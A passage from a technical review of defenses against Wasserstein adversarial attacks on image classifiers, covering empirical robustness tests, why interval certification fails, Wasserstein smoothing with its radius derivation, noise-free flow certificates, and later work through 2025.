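Hu and colleagues tested whether Wasserstein training protects against blurs and against shifts and rotations, the changes that motivated the distance. They applied fixed changes to every test image without searching for the worst case, so their test is much easier than that of Engstrom and colleagues.

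| Change | MNIST, ordinary | MNIST, Wasserstein-trained | CIFAR-10, ordinary | CIFAR-10, Wasserstein-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.9% | 92.8% | 94.8% | 84.4% |
| Shift 10% | 85.8% | 82.3% | 94.5% | 84.0% |
| Shift 20% | 48.3% | 49.3% | 93.6% | 81.7% |
| Rotation 10° | 97.7% | 88.7% | 86.6% | 81.3% |
| Rotation 20° | 91.9% | 79.1% | 64.1% | 70.6% |
| Blur, width 3 | 98.6% | 88.0% | 35.1% | 69.5% |
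| Blur, width 5 | 93.1% | 75.1% | 17.8% | 35.1% |
| Blur, width 7 | 62.4% | 58.4% | 15.4% | 24.7% |

Training clearly helped only on blurred CIFAR-10 photographs, though accuracy under the largest CIFAR-10 rotation also rose by 6.5 points. Nearly everywhere else, the trained network did worse than the ordinary one, mostly because its accuracy on unaltered images was lower. The 20% shift lowered the ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by only about a point, so training had little room to improve it.

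Blur may be the exception because it resembles the training images. An attack with an entropy term tends to spread each pixel's intensity to its neighbors, which is roughly what blurring does. The gain may not be specific to the Wasserstein distance. Hu and colleagues didn't include a network trained under an Lp bound, and Kireev and colleagues found that L2 training raises accuracy on CIFAR-10 corruptions, which include several blurs.

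Hu and colleagues offer two explanations for the disappointing results. One is that the networks are robust only within too small a radius. Their measurements support this for CIFAR-10, where even the mildest change in the test has a Wasserstein distance of about 0.8, while the largest budget at which they attacked the trained network was about 0.5. If so, better defenses would eventually protect against the shifts and rotations.

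The other explanation is that the threat model is too broad. A rotation has one parameter, and a defender who expects rotations can add rotated copies to the training set. A Wasserstein budget allows many kinds of rearrangement, most of them unlike rotations, and the network has to withstand them all. Hu and colleagues therefore propose restricting the attacker to smooth movements. They suggest, but did not test, limiting how much the movements differ from one another and blurring the gradient before each attack step so that the attack follows only its coarse pattern.

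The second explanation seems more serious. Including a one-pixel shift requires a radius of about 1 per channel, which would also let the attacker move each part of the image's intensity one pixel in any direction. Training already collapsed on digits at less than half that radius.

### Why pixel intervals fail

The re-evaluations are a reason to use certificates, which no later attack can overturn. Many certification methods first find the lowest and highest value each pixel can take, then pass these ranges through the network layer by layer. If the lowest possible score for the correct label is still higher than the highest possible score for every other label, no allowed change to the image can alter the prediction. Under an L-infinity bound of 8/255, the starting ranges are narrow, so the method can give useful bounds.

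Wong and colleagues noted that such defenses don't carry over to Wasserstein attacks. For example, in the two-pixel image with values 0.6 and 0.4, a budget of 0.1 lets the first pixel take any value from 0.5 to 0.7 and the second any value from 0.3 to 0.5. A neuron that adds the two pixels always outputs 1, because intensity only moves between them. The interval method treats the pixels as independent, so it bounds the neuron's output only between 0.8 and 1.2.

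In a real photograph the ranges become useless. Turning one black value white in a CIFAR-10 photograph with a total intensity of 1,536 means moving at most 1 unit of intensity from its neighbors, if they hold enough. That needs a radius of about 0.0007, a seventh of the 0.005 used by Wu and colleagues. Almost every value can therefore reach both 0 and 1 within the budget, except in large areas of pure black or white. The values can't all do so at once, but the ranges don't reflect that. They allow every possible image, so only a classifier that gives every image the same label could pass.

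### Wasserstein smoothing

Levine and Feizi published the first certificate for the Wasserstein threat model in 2019. It uses randomized smoothing, which runs a network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. If the network gives the same answer on nearly all the copies, a small change to the image can't change which answer is most common.

Levine and Feizi's method is new in adding noise to the flows of intensity between adjacent pixels. Whatever the noise removes from one pixel it adds to the next, so the total intensity stays the same, though some pixels may become negative. The Wasserstein distance in horizontal and vertical steps is the smallest total flow that turns one image into the other, so an existing L1 certificate applied to the flows is also a Wasserstein certificate for the image.

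#### The radius formula

The noise on each border follows a Laplace distribution with standard deviation σ, whose density falls off as

$$e^{-\sqrt2\,|t|/\sigma}$$

Suppose an attacker changes the image by a flow with an L1 norm of ρ. Adding noise to the attacked image is the same as adding shifted noise to the original, and the shift changes the probability density of any particular noisy copy by a factor of at most e^(√2ρ/σ). If the network chooses the winning label on a share p of the noisy copies, that share can fall by at most this factor, and the share of all other labels together can rise by at most the same factor. The label is therefore safe as long as

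$$p\,e^{-\sqrt2\rho/\sigma} \;\ge\; (1-p)\,e^{\sqrt2\rho/\sigma} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad \rho \le \frac{\sigma}{2\sqrt2}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Dividing by another √2 converts from horizontal and vertical steps to the straight-line distances that the attacks use:

$$R = \frac{\sigma}{4}\,\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With σ = 0.01 and p = 0.995, the ratio p/(1 − p) is 199, its logarithm is 5.29, and the radius is 0.0132.

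Adding noise increases the certified radius for a fixed p, but it also makes the network less accurate on the copies, which lowers p. The table shows the tradeoff. The median certified radius is the largest radius at which the method certifies the correct label for at least half of the test images.

| Images | σ | Accuracy on unaltered images | Median certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.005 | 98.7% | 0.0101 |
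| MNIST | 0.01 | 98.0% | 0.0132 |
| MNIST | 0.02 | 94.0% | 0.0095 |
| MNIST | 0.05 | 74.2% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.00005 | 87.0% | 0.000101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.0002 | 77.6% | 0.000223 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.001 | 61.7% | 0.000127 |

The number of samples also limits the certified radius. Levine and Feizi draw 10,000 noisy copies of each image and work at 95% confidence. Even if the network gives the same answer on all 10,000, they can only conclude that p is at least 0.9997, which gives a radius of 0.020 at σ = 0.01. The radius depends on p through a logarithm, so ten times as many samples would add only about 0.006.

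#### Flow noise against pixel noise

A simpler way to get a certificate is to add independent noise to every pixel and convert the ordinary L1 radius to a Wasserstein radius, since a Wasserstein distance of R limits the L1 change in the pixels to 2R. According to the formulas, the resulting radius is smaller than with flow noise by a factor of √2. The gap was larger in the experiments on digits, where the best median radius was 0.0062 with pixel noise and 0.0132 with flow noise.

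Levine and Feizi explain the rest of the gap by looking at the total brightness of a square patch k pixels wide, which a classifier might use to detect part of a digit. Pixel noise adds k² independent errors to this total. Under flow noise, exchanges inside the patch cancel, so only flow across the 4k pixel borders around its edge changes the total. For a patch 10 pixels wide, the variance is 100σ² with pixel noise and 40σ² with flow noise. The variances are equal at a width of 4 pixels, and for a single pixel the variance is four times higher with flow noise, so the method suits classifiers that rely more on broad shapes than on fine detail.

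#### How small the radii are

The best CIFAR-10 radius is about a sixtieth of the best MNIST radius, largely because the radius is a fraction of the image's total intensity. For a digit with a total intensity of 100, a radius of 0.0132 allows 1.3 units of intensity to move by one pixel. For a photograph with a total intensity of 1,536, a radius of 0.000223 allows 0.34 units to move by one pixel. Measured in these units, the two results differ by a factor of about four.

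Either way, the guarantee covers only tiny changes, which on CIFAR-10 means moving about a third of one color value's full range to an adjacent pixel. The smallest radius at which Wu and colleagues attacked CIFAR-10 networks, 0.001, is more than four times the guaranteed radius.

On MNIST, Levine and Feizi found that attacks needed a median radius about a hundred times the median certified radius to fool the smoothed classifier. For small changes to digits, it was more accurate under attack than every earlier practical defense they compared it with, including adversarial training. Adversarial training did better for large changes and on CIFAR-10.

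The gap could come from a loose certificate, a weak attack, or both. Levine and Feizi used projected Sinkhorn, the only attack available in 2019. On ordinary digit classifiers, the attacks published in 2020 need roughly a third of the radius that projected Sinkhorn does. The same reduction here would still leave a gap of about thirty times. On the adversarially trained digit network, the newer attacks needed far less than a third, so the gap may be smaller than that. Neither group that published these attacks tested them on a smoothed classifier. The certificates remain valid whatever the attack, but the comparison with adversarial training might now come out differently, because adversarial training lost most of its apparent robustness under the 2020 attacks.

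### Certificates without noise

Wegel and colleagues also used flows in 2021, but without the noise. Any image equals a fixed reference image plus a flow. Applying a flow is a linear operation, so it can be merged into the first layer of a network to give an equivalent network that takes flows as input. Existing tools that certify networks against L1 changes then work on this network without modification.

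This also avoids the interval problem. In the merged first layer, the weight on a border is the difference between the original weights of the two pixels on either side. If a neuron's original weights never differ by more than 0.3 between adjacent pixels, moving 0.1 of the intensity by one pixel can change the neuron's output by at most 0.03, however much it changes individual pixels. The certification tool starts from these narrow neuron ranges instead of pixel ranges.

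The choice of reference image affects how tight the certificate is, but not what the network computes. Wegel and colleagues tried six references on 100 MNIST digits, including random noise, a single bright pixel and other digits. The averages were similar, but the best reference varied from digit to digit. Every certificate is valid, so they could keep the largest for each digit, which helped substantially. They can also exclude flows that would make a pixel negative, which made the certified radius about 1.6 times as large in an example with a linear classifier.

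With a three-layer network of about 98% accuracy, the certified radii were about four times those of Wasserstein smoothing. A difference in units could account for up to a factor of √2 of this, because Wegel and colleagues measure distance in horizontal and vertical steps. They don't claim their guarantees are better in general. The tool they used scales very badly with a network's depth, whereas smoothing works with any classifier. They left larger experiments to future work.

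### What has followed since 2021

As of 2026, no new training method or certificate for pixel-level Wasserstein attacks on images appears to have come out since Wegel and colleagues' work in 2021.

In the only later use of Wasserstein smoothing, Wang, Xiong and Lou (2023) applied it to electrocardiograms as a defense against their own attack. It restored the correct label for some attacked recordings when the changes were small, but this gain shrank as the Wasserstein distance grew. Beyond 0.06, where the altered signals still looked fairly normal, the gain was small and constant. In two of their four test settings, it was very small at every distance. They conclude that time series need a stronger certificate.

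Their certified radii call for some caution. With σ at 0.01 and 100 noisy copies per signal, they report that the share of certified signals falls as the radius grows, then levels off above 0.1. Certifying a radius of 0.1 at this noise level requires the network to err on at most about one noisy copy in two trillion. A sample of 100 can't establish that, and they describe no correction for sampling error. At 95% confidence, 100 copies that all receive the same label support a radius of about 0.012.

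Newer Wasserstein defenses mostly address shifts of a whole dataset. *Certifying Model Accuracy under Distribution Shifts* (2022) certifies a model's average accuracy rather than its individual predictions. *Wasserstein distributional adversarial training for deep neural networks* (2025) builds a training method from attacks on whole datasets.

*Iterative Sampling Methods for Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) adds an entropy term to this dataset-level problem, as projected Sinkhorn does for single images. On MNIST, its networks were more accurate than the baseline under L2 attacks of every size. Accuracy depended strongly on the amount of smoothing, with light smoothing working best against small attacks and heavier smoothing against large ones. The networks were trained on L2 changes of about 4% of an image's L2 norm, and their accuracy against attacks that move intensity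 between pixels is still untested.
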